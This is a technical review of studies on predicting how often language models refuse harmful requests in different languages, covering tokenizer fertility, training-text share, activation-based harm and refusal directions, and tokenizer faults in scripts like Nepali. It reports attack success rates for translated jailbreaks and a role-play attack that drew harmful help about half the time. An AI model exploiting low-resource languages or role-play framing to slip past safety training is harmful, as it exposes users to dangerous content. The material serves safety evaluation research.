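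Another result fits the view more directly. Zhang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the results and tried to predict which replies were safe. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen safe reply as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average safety rate of the language | 0.529 |
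| Average safety rate of the model | 0.701 |
| Average safety rate of the model in that language | 0.711 |
| Average safety rate of the prompt in that language | 0.894 |
| The full equation | 0.939 |

Predictions based on language alone were hardly better than guessing, and knowing the language added almost nothing once the model was known. Even a proxy that perfectly ranked these ten languages by average safety would therefore have helped very little. The prompt mattered most, so a refusal rate also depends on which requests a test contains.

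Models that refused one kind of harmful request also tended to refuse others. Zhang and colleagues looked for separate patterns among the harm categories and found that one factor was more than seven times as strong as the next. This fits the view that refusal is largely a general tendency that training instils, although the ratio was only about three on a second dataset.

### Why some models do worst in English

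English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, which contradicts the capability view. The pattern doesn't come from counting the same model at several settings, because it also appeared in 6 of 16 models when each was counted at one setting. Among Grok models, it was strongest in versions that answer without reasoning first. These gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions.

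Replies that showed incomprehension explain little of this. They were most common in Javanese, where they made up only about 4% of Grok's replies, and excluding them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point in every language the audit covered.

On XSafety, the second set of prompts, the number of configurations that did worst in English was again 22, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Six of the ten languages were new, so some configurations may have stopped doing worst in English only because they did even worse in a new language. Still, the result changed for half the Grok configurations, so it is not a fixed product of Grok's safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they have no data on the companies' training and did not test this explanation.

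The prompts may also favour the reversal because they were written in English. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 accurately translated prompts with unusually large gaps and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. In some cases the translation was faithful but sounded less threatening. Such prompts could be more effective in English. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would affect every model, whereas only some families show the reversal. That is a fair point, but models may differ in how strongly they respond to American names and slang.

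Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models in many more languages and found that translating attacks made them less successful on one model and more successful on another. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 13.0% of the time with the original English wording and 5.3% on average in translation. For Olmo 3.1 32B the figures were 0% and 13.7%. Olmo's results look much as the capability view would predict, with rates of 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian. Llama was easier to attack in Japanese (14.5%) and Korean (11.0%) than in Maltese (2.9%) or Tagalog (1.4%), which have much less text online. Some of Llama's low rates may come from replies too poor to count as harmful, but a line fitted to Olmo would still predict Llama's rates badly.

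In Amharic, the attack success rate across the eight models ranged from 0.6% for Qwen 3.5 27B to 9.6% for Llama. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that a model's safety depends more on its safety training than on its size. The Apertus results partly support this. Attacks succeeded more often on the 70-billion-parameter version (13.0%) than on the 8-billion one (10.1%), and least often on the later 8-billion version (1.9%). But the later version also scores higher on general exams, so different training and better ability could both have contributed to its lower rate.

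Only three of the ten languages Zhang and colleagues tested are low-resource, so their results may not extend to languages that a model barely knows, where the capability view is strongest. They also tested mostly the small or fast versions of companies' models.

### Translation of the test prompts

Poor translation of the prompts explains little of the difference in safety. Zhang and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.11 to 0.21 between automatic translation quality scores and safe answers. The scores' correlation with τ, the prompt-specific gap, was about −0.10, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variance in τ.

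The automatic scores are rough. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese, and such random error makes a real relation look weaker. But the native speakers' ratings of 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali correlated even less with safety and with τ than the automatic scores did.

A few severe translation errors did matter. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Zhang and colleagues found six serious mistranslations among the prompts with the 50 largest gaps, where about two would be expected by chance. In one, the Bengali translation turned a question about illegal drugs into a question about medicines, so a model that answers it more readily than the English version is not necessarily less safe in Bengali. Checking the few prompts with extreme results would probably be a better use of a translator's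 time than polishing every translation.

All of these findings concern the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well each model translates, so the weak correlations are not evidence against using translation ability as a proxy.

Their tokenizer check is just as easy to misread. They divided the number of tokens in each translated prompt by the number in the English original, and found almost no correlation between this ratio, called fertility, and τ (0.011). But τ excludes whatever makes a whole language harder, because γ already accounts for it. Fertility could still help predict the average for Swahili even if it doesn't explain why one Swahili prompt is unusually hard. The check also used a single OpenAI tokenizer for models from all five companies.

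### Predicting within one model family

The shared-tokenizer argument rules out one line for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint could still have its own, and a developer with a single model needs only that one. If the model's safety training stays fixed, differences in refusal between languages might follow differences in ability. Safety training in English alone could strengthen this relation, because refusal in other languages would then depend on how well the model connects them with English. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, English-only DPO raised the safety rate in all five low-resource languages and left their order unchanged, with Bengali first, followed by Urdu, Pashto, Kurdish and Swahili.

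Such a relation can also change with model size within the same family. Before the extra training, the order of the same five languages was nearly reversed in the smallest Qwen, with Kurdish first and Urdu last. The rank correlation between the two sizes is −0.8. Fertility gives the same order for both sizes, so if it predicted one ranking well, it would get the other almost backwards. Sampling error could reorder languages with similar rates, but it can't explain a Bengali rate of 12.8% in one model and 53.3% in the other. A coarser prediction would have worked, because every size was much safer in the five high-resource languages than in any of the five low-resource ones.

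A fixed training policy doesn't guarantee a relation with fertility either, as the results for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 showed when users invited the models to agree. It also doesn't mean that every language received the same training. A developer might have safety examples in Hindi and Bengali but none in Amharic, and the tested languages are likely to be the ones that received examples. A line fitted to the tested languages could then overestimate refusal in Amharic, even if ability explained every other difference. The developer can check its training data for such gaps, but a company that builds on someone else's model often can't.

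Thorough multilingual safety training can also make a proxy unnecessary. After training with the penalty, the larger Qwen's safety rates in the ten languages ranged from 91.1% to 99.4%. Predicting each rate from the average of the other nine would have been off by about three percentage points, compared with about 40 before the training. A line fitted to the earlier checkpoint would still have predicted large differences between languages, so a developer who retrains a model has to measure its safety again in several languages before using any proxy for the rest.

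## The view that prediction needs a signal specific to safety

Safety training can change how often a model refuses requests in Amharic while leaving its tokenizer and most of its exam scores unchanged. It also changes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. A predictor could therefore use activations to measure how the model represents harm in the new language instead of how well it knows the language. Unlike fertility, such a measure could predict different refusal rates for two checkpoints of the same model.

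General ability measures are also least informative in languages that a model handles poorly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto, includes Global-MMLU exam scores for three open chat models in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B averaged 25.7%, about the score expected from guessing, but refused 73% of harmful requests in those languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher, at 30.9%, and refused only 28%.

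### Low refusal where the model separates harm

Aziz and colleagues tested 23 languages using machine translations of the same harmful and harmless English prompts. They grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (the four above plus Burmese and Khmer). They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives averages over Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B.

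| Resource level | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87.9% | 1.1% |
| Medium | 78.9% | 1.7% |
| Low | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The models rarely refused harmless requests, except in Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8% of them and Gemma 30.4%. In low-resource languages, the models refused an average of 44% of harmful requests, but the rate varied widely between models. The other 56% did not necessarily get harmful answers, because the judge was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals.

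If the comprehension argument is right, refusal falls because the model fails to recognize harm. Aziz and colleagues checked this with their harmfulness score, the dot product of a prompt's activations with the direction v. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference, (4, 3), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, and one with activations (1, 1) scores 1.4.

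Aziz and colleagues computed v using only prompts in the ten high-resource languages, taking the last token of each prompt in one middle layer. None of these prompts were in Amharic, so the score can separate harmful from harmless Amharic prompts only if the model represents harm somewhat similarly in Amharic and those ten languages.

The measure of separation was AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. A complete lack of information about harm therefore can't explain many of the missing refusals.

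### The downward shift in scores

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score falls by the same amount. Here are some invented scores for three harmful and three harmless prompts in each of two languages:

| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Amharic | 2, 3, 4 | −3, −1, 2.5 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 |

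In Amharic, the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one in eight of the nine pairs. But a threshold of 5, which works perfectly in English, would miss every harmful prompt. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch all three but also flag one harmless prompt.

In all three models, harmful prompts did score lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues then raised the scores artificially by adding multiples of v to the activations. This increased refusal in low-resource languages, though refusal peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages. The increase is some evidence that low scores contribute to low refusal. But the models still didn't refuse some harmful prompts after the addition, so a low score can't be the whole cause.

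A few labelled examples can correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues took equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language and chose the threshold that classified them best. One or two examples of each often improved the classifier's F1 score on other prompts in that language. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags.

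When a version of the classifier that uses ten directions instead of one was calibrated in one low-resource language and tested in another, Gemma's average F1 was 0.908, almost the same as the 0.912 it scored when both steps used the same language. The average fell from 0.843 to 0.792 for Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 for Llama. Calling every prompt in the test set harmful would score about 0.70, which is better than Llama's average with a threshold from another language.

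### A good detector of harm can be a bad predictor of refusal

The recalibrated classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful. The developer in the Amharic example chose the prompts and already knows which are harmful, but wants to know how many of them the model will refuse. The share of harmful prompts that the classifier detects can be very different from the share that the model refuses. With 32 Amharic examples of each type, the classifier for Qwen correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful Amharic prompts, but the unmodified model refused 4.4%. On *IndoSafety*, a test in Indonesian and related languages, the classifiers missed about 5% of harmful prompts, while the unmodified models refused between 6.0% and 16.2%.

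Recalibration may even discard the useful information. If harmful prompts get fewer refusals because their scores are lower, the drop in scores is what a developer needs to know, and lowering the threshold compensates for it. A developer could instead keep one threshold t for all languages:

predicted refusal rate = share of harmful prompts with a score above t

The developer would choose t to match the refusal rates already measured in ten languages, then apply it to Amharic. This method follows naturally from the downward shift, but Aziz and colleagues did not try it.

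It would also fail if refusal depends on something the score doesn't capture. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed a separate harm direction for English and each of five Indian languages from pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts. In a middle layer, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the others, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. Yet Kompella and Mahajan report that the model refuses unevenly across languages. Similar directions therefore don't guarantee similar refusal rates.

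The difference in activations between cases in which the model refused and cases in which it complied was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. The harmfulness scores of the two groups differed by at most 0.95 standard deviations, so they overlapped a lot. The length of the harm direction before scaling varied more between languages than its angle did. It was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so a developer might learn more from the length than from the angle.

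Where activations are measured also matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the fixed text that chat software adds after it. Prompts cluster by whether they are harmful at the first position and by whether the model refuses them at the second. The two groupings are not always strongly correlated, so a developer who wants to predict refusal may do better to measure at the second position.

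### Less than 10% of the English signal

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that harm remains visible in low-resource languages. The researchers machine-translated prompts from an English safety test into four African languages (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili), and native speakers corrected the translations and adapted them to local usage. The researchers then measured how much of the English signal remained in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

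For each language they subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, without scaling the result to length one. If e is this difference in English and d is the difference in another language, then:

retained signal = 100 × (e · d) ÷ (e · e)

A value of 100% means that harmful and harmless prompts in the tested language are as far apart along the English direction as English prompts are. With the corrected translations, the value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27.3%. Rewriting the prompts for local usage changed these figures little. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm.

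Retained signal measures the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, as a share of the gap in English. It doesn't account for how much the scores vary within each group, which also affects AUC, so a language with a small gap can still have a high AUC. Suppose the average scores are 10 points apart in English and 1 point apart in Twi, so that Twi retains 10% of the signal. If the Twi scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUC is 0.92. If the standard deviation is 2, the AUC is 0.64, though retained signal is still 10%.

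The distinction can't fully reconcile the two studies, though. Six of the 12 values are negative, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. An AUC far above 0.5 is hard to obtain when that happens. Yet Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance for three of these six cases: Qwen in Swahili, Qwen in Amharic and Llama in Amharic.

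The choice of harmless prompts is a more likely explanation. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their English prompts from one dataset, their Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from others, and their Twi prompts from a collection of parallel text. Their harmful-minus-harmless difference therefore includes any differences in topic, length or style between the sources, which vary by language. They also used a direction taken from English alone and, for Llama, a later layer. Computing both measures on the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

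Neither measure clearly tracks refusal in the cases the studies share. Llama kept more of the English signal in Swahili than in Amharic (27.3% compared with −7.4%) and also refused more harmful requests in Swahili (38.6% compared with 9.8%). Qwen kept almost equally little of the signal in both languages, but refused 22.9% of harmful requests in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

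Even a high AUC may be misleading if the harmless prompts are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a general dataset of ordinary instructions and their harmful ones from safety tests. A score could separate the two sets by vocabulary or tone without measuring harm.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this in English and nine other languages. For each of two prompt sets, they trained a simple classifier on English activations and applied it unchanged to the other languages. The easy set combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The hard set came from XSTest, which includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

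On the easy set, Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of at least 0.977 in every language. On the hard set, the average loss was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic the AUC fell to 0.561, and its confidence interval included 0.5. Aya Expanse 8B showed much the same pattern.

Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small model and checked the quality by translating them back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal quality scores, but the AUC for Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. An overall score could still be high, however, when a translation loses the one word that separates a harmful request from its harmless counterpart. Their paper also describes both parts of XSTest as safe requests, which is probably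 a mistake, since XSTest has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the same numbers they used as harmful and harmless.

The AUC may fall because the classifier learned to detect a coming refusal in English, and the model rarely refuses in Amharic. Balani and Panda measured activations after the text that chat software adds, where prompts tend to cluster by whether the model refuses them. The model could therefore still recognize harm in Amharic. A classifier that detects a coming refusal would be an advantage for a developer trying to predict refusal.

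### From a score to a refusal rate

Balani and Panda did not measure refusal, but Aziz and colleagues did, for the same Qwen model in eight of the same languages. Neither paper compares the two sets of results.

| Language | AUC, easy prompts | AUC, hard prompts | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 89.5% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 85.1% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 85.7% |
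| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 81.3% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 82.5% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 66.3% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 22.9% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 4.4% |

The AUC on easy prompts is nearly the same in the first six languages, so it could not have predicted Hindi's lower refusal rate. The AUC on hard prompts has a rank correlation of 0.95 with refusal. A straight line fitted to the first six languages predicts a refusal rate of 26% for Swahili, close to the measured 23%. For Amharic it predicts a value below zero, which a developer would read as almost no refusals. The measured rate was 4%. By contrast, the line fitted to the best-served languages in Dahir's pilot predicted far too high a value for Swahili.

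The good result for Swahili depends heavily on Hindi, without which the line predicts 53%. The languages with lower AUCs are also mostly those with less text online, so eight languages are too few to show that the score predicts anything beyond what resource level already does. It's also easy to find one measure that fits after seeing the refusal rates.

The closest thing to a direct comparison within one study is *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), which measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate in the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B in five languages. The measure, the silhouette score, is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In English, the score was 0.356 and the model did not refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts. The corresponding figures were 0.169 and 24.7% in Belarusian, 0.085 and 61.5% in Yoruba, 0.065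 and 92.0% in Tajik, and 0.046 and 87.9% in Bashkir. Languages with lower scores had fewer refusals, except that Tajik had fewer than Bashkir despite its higher score. However, Ivanova did not use the scores to predict refusal in a language left out of the fit. Her study also raises doubts about an earlier claim that the refusal direction is universal. The research behind that claim covered only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba, and Ivanova found that the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially from the English one.

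No study appears to have used a harmfulness score to predict refusal rates in held-out languages. Aziz and colleagues already have the scores and refusal rates for 23 languages and three models, so they could run this test without collecting new data. They could also check whether the score predicts refusal rates better than a language's share of Common Crawl does.

### What the score costs

A harmfulness score is harder to obtain than fertility because it requires the model's weights and translated prompts. If easy prompts hide the differences that matter, the harmless prompts must closely resemble the harmful ones, and someone who knows Amharic should check that the translations preserve the distinction. The score takes little computation because the model only reads each prompt and doesn't write a reply.

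The developer saves the cost of generating and grading the replies that a full safety test would need. That saving is large if native speakers would do the grading but small if an automated judge would, because a developer who has the weights and the translated prompts can generate the replies for little extra. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels in low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them, with the lowest agreement, 88%, in Burmese. But their annotators read the replies in machine translation, so they could have missed some errors.

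A harmfulness score is more attractive when developers can't trust the automated grader used to measure refusals, because the score doesn't depend on it. Llama's measured refusal rate in Korean, for example, was 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and about 45 points higher with PolyGuard. But to predict a refusal rate from the score, developers must fit it to measured rates in other languages, so the grader's errors in those rates also affect the prediction.

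## Whether tokenizer measures say more than the amount of training text

Fertility is much easier to obtain than a harmfulness score, but a language's share of Common Crawl is even easier to obtain. Fertility is therefore worth measuring only if it improves a prediction that already uses the amount of training text.

There is good reason to doubt that tokenizer measures add information beyond the amount of training text. A shortage of training text can both raise fertility and lower refusal, so the two can be correlated across languages even if a better tokenizer would not change refusal. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this confounding in their work on accuracy. Shah and colleagues, however, call their correlation between fertility and agreement causal evidence, although they never put fertility and resource tier in the same regression.

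Fertility can help a developer predict refusal in Amharic even if the correlation between them is confounded by the amount of training text. It may even measure that amount better than Common Crawl share, which is the same for every model, because fertility comes from the model's own tokenizer and may reflect the text its developer collected. But a developer who plans to make a model safer by replacing its tokenizer is assuming that fertility itself affects safety.

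### A regression with both predictors

The usual way to separate the two is to put both in one regression:

predicted refusal rate = a + b × fertility + c × amount of text

Here b estimates how refusal differs between languages with the same amount of training text but different fertility. If fertility adds no information beyond the amount of text, b should be close to zero.

The difficulty is that few such languages exist. When two predictors are closely correlated, the estimates of b and c depend on the handful of languages where they come apart. If every variable is measured in standard deviations, then

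b = (F − T × R) ÷ (1 − R²)

where F is the correlation of fertility with refusal, T is the correlation of text with refusal, and R is the correlation between fertility and text. The formula for c swaps F and T. Here are two invented studies with nearly the same data:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of text with refusal (T) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of fertility with refusal (F) | −0.75 | −0.80 |
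| Correlation of fertility with text (R) | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Coefficient of text (c) | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Coefficient of fertility (b) | −0.16 | −0.66 |

The correlations with refusal differ by only 0.05, but text appears four times as important as fertility in study A, and the reverse is true in study B. This happens because the formula divides by 1 − R², which is only 0.19, and so multiplies small differences by about five. The standard errors are also 2.3 times as large as they would be if fertility and text were unrelated. A nonsignificant coefficient for fertility may mean that it adds nothing, or that the study had too few languages to tell.

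A significant coefficient on fertility can still partly reflect the amount of training text. Common Crawl share is only a rough measure of the text a particular model was trained on, so the real amount can vary with fertility even when the share is held constant.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, by Yoo, Rozen and Harris, includes a regression of this kind. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the same 50 questions in 31 languages. The model answered as itself and in 30 roles, such as a prisoner or a shaman. For each language, they averaged the activations over the answers the model gave as itself and subtracted the average over the role-played ones. They call the result the assistant axis.

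They then measured each axis in two ways. Its length is the distance between the ordinary and role-played answers in the model's activations. Its cosine similarity to the English axis shows how closely the directions of the two axes match, and ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. Neither measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, so a language could have a long axis that closely matches the English one even if the model answers every harmful request in that language.

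The regression measured fertility in tokens per character and covered the 30 languages other than English:

| | Length of the axis | Similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with fertility | −0.755 | −0.875 |
| Correlation with Common Crawl share | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Coefficient of share, with both predictors | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |
| Coefficient of fertility, with both predictors | not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

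Fertility correlated strongly with the length of the axis, but had no detectable relation to it once the regression included the share. For similarity, both fertility and the share remained significant, with coefficients of about the same size. From the correlations alone, fertility would have seemed to matter for both length and similarity.

The apparent importance of share also depends a good deal on which languages and measures the regression includes. When Yoo and colleagues dropped four languages without spaces between words and counted tokens per word, the coefficient of share for similarity rose from 0.485 to 0.649. In a different regression for length, adding the overall size of the activations in each language cut the coefficient of share from 0.815 to 0.581. Share remained significant each time.

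The surviving relation between fertility and similarity may come from how Yoo and colleagues measured the axis rather than from an effect of the tokenizer on the model's persona. They averaged activations over all the tokens in an answer, and they point out that averaging over many small word pieces, each with little meaning, could by itself make an axis look less like the English one. A refusal rate involves no such averaging, so if this explains the relation, the relation gives no reason to expect fertility to predict refusal.

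Common Crawl share is also a poor measure of Qwen's training text in at least one language. Chinese has one of the largest shares in the study, but its axis is the least similar to the English one (0.621) among high-resource languages. It is also the longest axis of any language, including English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Alibaba probably used more Chinese text than the share implies. If the share is wrong for other languages too, the coefficient of fertility may partly reflect the effect of training text.

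They did measure harmful answers, in nine languages, using an attack that asks the model to play an unscrupulous character. The attack produced clear harmful help 51.1% of the time. They used these answers to test a way of altering the model's activations and did not compare them with fertility. Nine languages would also be too few to separate fertility from Common Crawl share. The fertility regression covers only Qwen. In Llama 3.3 70B, even the correlations of the two axis measures with Common Crawl share were much weaker than in Qwen, at 0.529 for length and 0.482 for similarity.

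### Adding translation ability

If fertility and the amount of text both matter only because they affect how well a model knows a language, a direct measure of ability should make both redundant. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, tested this for the variety of models' answers. They gave 23 open models 30 open-ended prompts in each of 13 languages, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and measured how similar the answers were. They subtracted the similarity between answers that different people wrote to the same prompt, and called the difference the homogenization gap. The gap averaged 0.200, and a larger gap means a model repeats itself more. The gap does not measure safety, since a model can reliably refuse harmful requests in very repetitive wording.

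Davey and colleagues tried to predict the gap from four quantities:

- translation ability, scored on 1,012 sentences that the model translated from English
- resource level, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles in the language
- fertility, measured as tokens on parallel text relative to English
- morphology, measured by how many different word forms the language uses in that text

The regression included an adjustment for each model and each language. Without these adjustments, results from 21 models tested in Basque would count as 21 separate pieces of evidence about languages like Basque. A developer who pools safety results from many models needs the same precaution, because testing more models doesn't increase the number of languages tested.

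Translation ability was significant in every version of the regression. In the main version, a one-standard-deviation increase in translation ability was associated with a gap about 0.04 larger. Fertility was never significant, and its coefficient never exceeded 0.006 in absolute value. Resource level became significant only when Davey and colleagues scored each model's translation relative to other models in the same language. This scoring removes differences between languages from the ability measure, and resource level then accounted for some of them in the regression. The coefficients of correlated predictors can shift in this way even when the language models don't change.

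Before the researchers subtracted the human figure, fertility did predict how similar a model's answers were. But it also correlated with the similarity of the human answers, which the models' tokenizers can't have affected. Studies of refusal have no such human baseline, so a similarly misleading correlation would be harder to spot.

The result is still weak evidence about a language like Amharic. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and Basque is the only one with little training text. Fertility was at most about 2.5 times the English level, so the data don't include the languages where high fertility might do the most damage.

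Translation ability isn't clearly the better measure for the developer either. When Davey and colleagues averaged over models, its correlation with the gap across languages was only 0.06. It helped predict which models would repeat themselves more in a given language, but the developer has one model and needs to compare languages.

### High fertility without a shortage of text

A better way to separate fertility from the amount of text is to find cases where something other than text sets fertility. *LAMB* (2026), a study of models for Latin, contains one. Across 12 tokenizers, lower fertility went with higher scores on four of five tasks, with correlations from −0.78 to −0.94. *LAMB* notes that this may partly reflect overlap between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. The study's own model was trained on different text from its tokenizer, and it fits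 the pattern less well, because it has the highest fertility of the models built for Latin but also the highest scores.

*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, a study of Nepali by Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, traces high fertility to a single line of code. Before a tokenizer learns which characters to merge, a pre-tokenizer cuts the text into chunks, normally words. The tokenizer can then merge characters within a chunk but not across chunks. Many pre-tokenizers use a rule inherited from GPT-2 that defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali writes most vowels as signs attached to consonants, and Unicode, the standard list of characters, classes these signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore breaks a Nepali word at every vowel sign, so the word "Nepali", written in its own script, becomes six chunks.

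Because a chunk needs at least one token, this sets a minimum:

number of tokens ≥ number of chunks

Under the GPT-2 rule, Nepali fertility cannot fall below 4.67 tokens per word, however much Nepali text the tokenizer is trained on. Under a rule that also accepts marks, the minimum is 1.14. Regmi and colleagues checked this by raising the Nepali share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%. Fertility changed by 1.7% under the GPT-2 rule and by 33.9% under the rule that accepts marks. When only the rule differed, with the same text and vocabulary size, the tokenizer with the GPT-2 rule used 4.78 tokens per word and the other used 1.58.

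Regmi and colleagues found this fault in 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models whose pre-tokenizers they could classify. It raised the number of chunks in all 17 scripts of this type that they examined, by a factor of 1.47 in Tibetan and 9.02 in Thai, and had no effect on Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese writing. They did not include Amharic, which should not be affected because Unicode encodes each Amharic consonant and its vowel together as one letter.

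A developer therefore can't assume that high fertility indicates a shortage of text. Llama 3 has the faulty rule and uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word. DeepSeek-V3 uses 4.29 even though its rule accepts marks, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of text in the script. The two figures are close, but only DeepSeek-V3's mainly reflects a shortage of text. A developer can check for this with little compute by running the pre-tokenizer alone and counting the chunks per word. If fertility is barely above that count, as it was in all five languages where Regmi and colleagues trained faulty tokenizers, it reflects the rule and not the amount of text.

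The fault also gives researchers languages with plenty of text and high fertility, which a regression needs to separate the effects of the two. Qwen 2.5 has the faulty rule, so it probably cuts Hindi words into more pieces than Swahili words, which use the Latin alphabet. Yet Aziz and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter version refused 66.3% of harmful requests in Hindi and 22.9% in Swahili. Hindi has more text online, so the refusal rates in this pair match the difference in text, not the difference in fertility. One pair of languages can't settle the question, but researchers can make the same comparison with many others.

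### A causal test

A researcher could test directly whether fertility affects refusal by comparing two models that have the same training text and safety training but tokenizers that differ in fertility. Nobody appears to have published such a test that measures refusal, though parts of it exist.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study on the tokenizer side. It compares 14 models of about a billion parameters each, trained with the same design, starting values and mix of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text, but each with a different tokenizer. It measures how much accuracy each model lost when questions contained typing errors, unusual spellings and similar changes. Fertility didn't explain the differences. The model whose tokenizer had the highest fertility, which reads text one byte at a time, lost 22% of its accuracy, a smaller loss than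 nine of the other models had. The smallest loss was 17%, for a model whose tokenizer had learned its vocabulary from English alone. The models had no safety training, so we can't tell from them whether fertility affects refusal. The tokenizers also differed in many ways besides fertility.

Neuwinger and colleagues gave several models the same multilingual safety training. Before this training, Llama refused 25.0% of harmless Amharic requests that closely resembled harmful ones, and Apertus refused 14.3%. Afterwards, neither refused any. But the models differed in their original training text as well as their tokenizers, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

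The faulty and repaired tokenizers from the Nepali study would make a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in whether a word may contain marks. Researchers could train such a pair on a mix of languages, train one model with each, and give both the same instruction and safety training. They would then send both models the same harmful and harmless requests in every language and record refusals, usable harmful answers and incomprehension responses. English would serve as a control, since the repair hardly changes its fertility:

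effect in Hindi = change in refusal in Hindi − change in refusal in English

If the repair raised refusal from 50% to 62% in Hindi and from 90% to 92% in English (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 10 points (12 minus 2). A real effect should also be larger in Malayalam, where the repair cut fertility from 7.48 to 2.11, than in Hindi, where it cut fertility from 3.36 to 1.32. It should be close to zero in Swahili. Comparing each language with itself matters because, as Meister notes, languages such as Tamil and German differ greatly in bits per byte whatever the tokenizer.

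The researchers would have to decide what "the same training text" means. Developers usually set a budget in tokens, and a model with high fertility gets through less text on that budget. Regmi and colleagues trained three small models to measure the difference this makes:

| Tokenizer | Training tokens | Bits per byte, Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 |
| Repaired | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 |
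| Faulty, with as much text as the repaired | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 |

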